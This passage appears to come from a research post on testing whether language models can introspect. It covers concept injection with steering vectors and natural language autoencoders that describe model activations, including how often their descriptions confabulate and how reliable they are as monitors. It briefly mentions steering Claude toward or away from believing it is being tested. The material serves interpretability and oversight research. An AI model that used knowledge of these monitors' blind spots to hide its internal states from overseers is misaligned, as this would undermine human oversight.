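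Two prompts from the discussion under the post address the objection. One asks the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing, so that it can also mention the injected concept after answering "no". Lindsey tried this and got similar results. The other tells the model that some trials contain thoughts about a particular concept, but names a concept other than the injected one. If injecting "aardvarks" only made the model more likely to mention them, this prompt would favor "no".

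The crossed test removes much of this incentive by turning the vector off and allowing only a letter as the answer. The choice of vector still matters, because a vector made from garbled text could directly make the answer "garbled" more likely, whereas a bread vector has no obvious connection to that answer.

A researcher could also test whether a model's reports of repetition depend on its representation of repetition. The researcher would find the average difference between the model's activations on doubled and ordinary passages, then remove that difference from its activations on doubled passages. If the model still reports the repetition just as accurately, its reports must rest on something else. Adding the difference to activations on ordinary passages is less informative, because this might directly make the model more likely to report repetition.

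The result may depend on how far the passage is from the question. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* tested a model with ordinary fine-tuning and found a correlation of up to 0.86 between a replaced value and the model's report for neurons in layer 2 at tokens close to the question. For late layers and earlier tokens, the correlation was no better than chance.

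### Comparing the report with the activations

A natural language autoencoder describes activations without relying on the steered model's own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

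‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

Steering does change the descriptions. When the researchers steered Claude Opus 4.6 toward or away from the idea that it was in a test, the descriptions mentioned testing more or less often, even on exam questions where the model's own replies never mentioned it. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected vectors for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B. Their autoencoder, trained on activations from layer 24, mentioned the injected concept more often when given activations from layers 12 or 18 instead. So an autoencoder that reads only one late layer may miss an injection made at a much earlier layer.

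In the crossed test, a researcher could obtain descriptions for the tokens of both the passage and the question. If the steered model calls an intact passage repetitive, and the descriptions for the passage tokens also mention repetition, that is evidence that the model's record of the passage was distorted. If those descriptions are of an ordinary passage, the error more likely arose when the model read the record or chose its answer.

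The descriptions need checking because they often contain false claims about the text. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, including one for Gemma-3-27B. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in their descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. But a second language model, given the same descriptions, picked the text's true continuation from ten options 97 to 99 percent of the time. A description can evidently convey a text's general content while getting most of the details wrong.

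The claim "This sentence appears twice" is about a detail, and there is direct evidence that autoencoders handle such details badly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the reconstructor instead of a human reader to judge which descriptions fitted an activation. The reconstructor ranked the right description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original description above a version with one false claim in only 60.2 percent of 35 cases, about one and a half standard errors above chance.

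Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than details, and trusting claims more when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Neither rule is fully reliable for claims about repetition. Before its main training, their verbalizer was trained on summaries that Claude wrote under instructions that suggested noting when patterns "repeat, mirror, or continue from earlier in the text". The verbalizer may therefore mention repetition whether or not the text repeats. Steered activations are also unlike anything in its training, which used activations from ordinary text.

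Training an autoencoder to be more truthful could make it worse at detecting injected concepts. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded theirs for claims that matched the text and penalised false ones. Its claims became more accurate, but it mentioned injected concepts less often. This may be because injected concepts are absent from the text, so mentioning them is treated as an error.

The four cells can be used to measure how reliable the autoencoder's descriptions are. Someone who doesn't know which cell a description comes from should judge whether it mentions garbling, repetition or an odd topic. Comparing these judgments for intact and damaged passages without steering gives a d′ for the autoencoder. If that d′ is close to zero for repetition, the descriptions can't show whether a steered model's report of repetition reflects the stored text.
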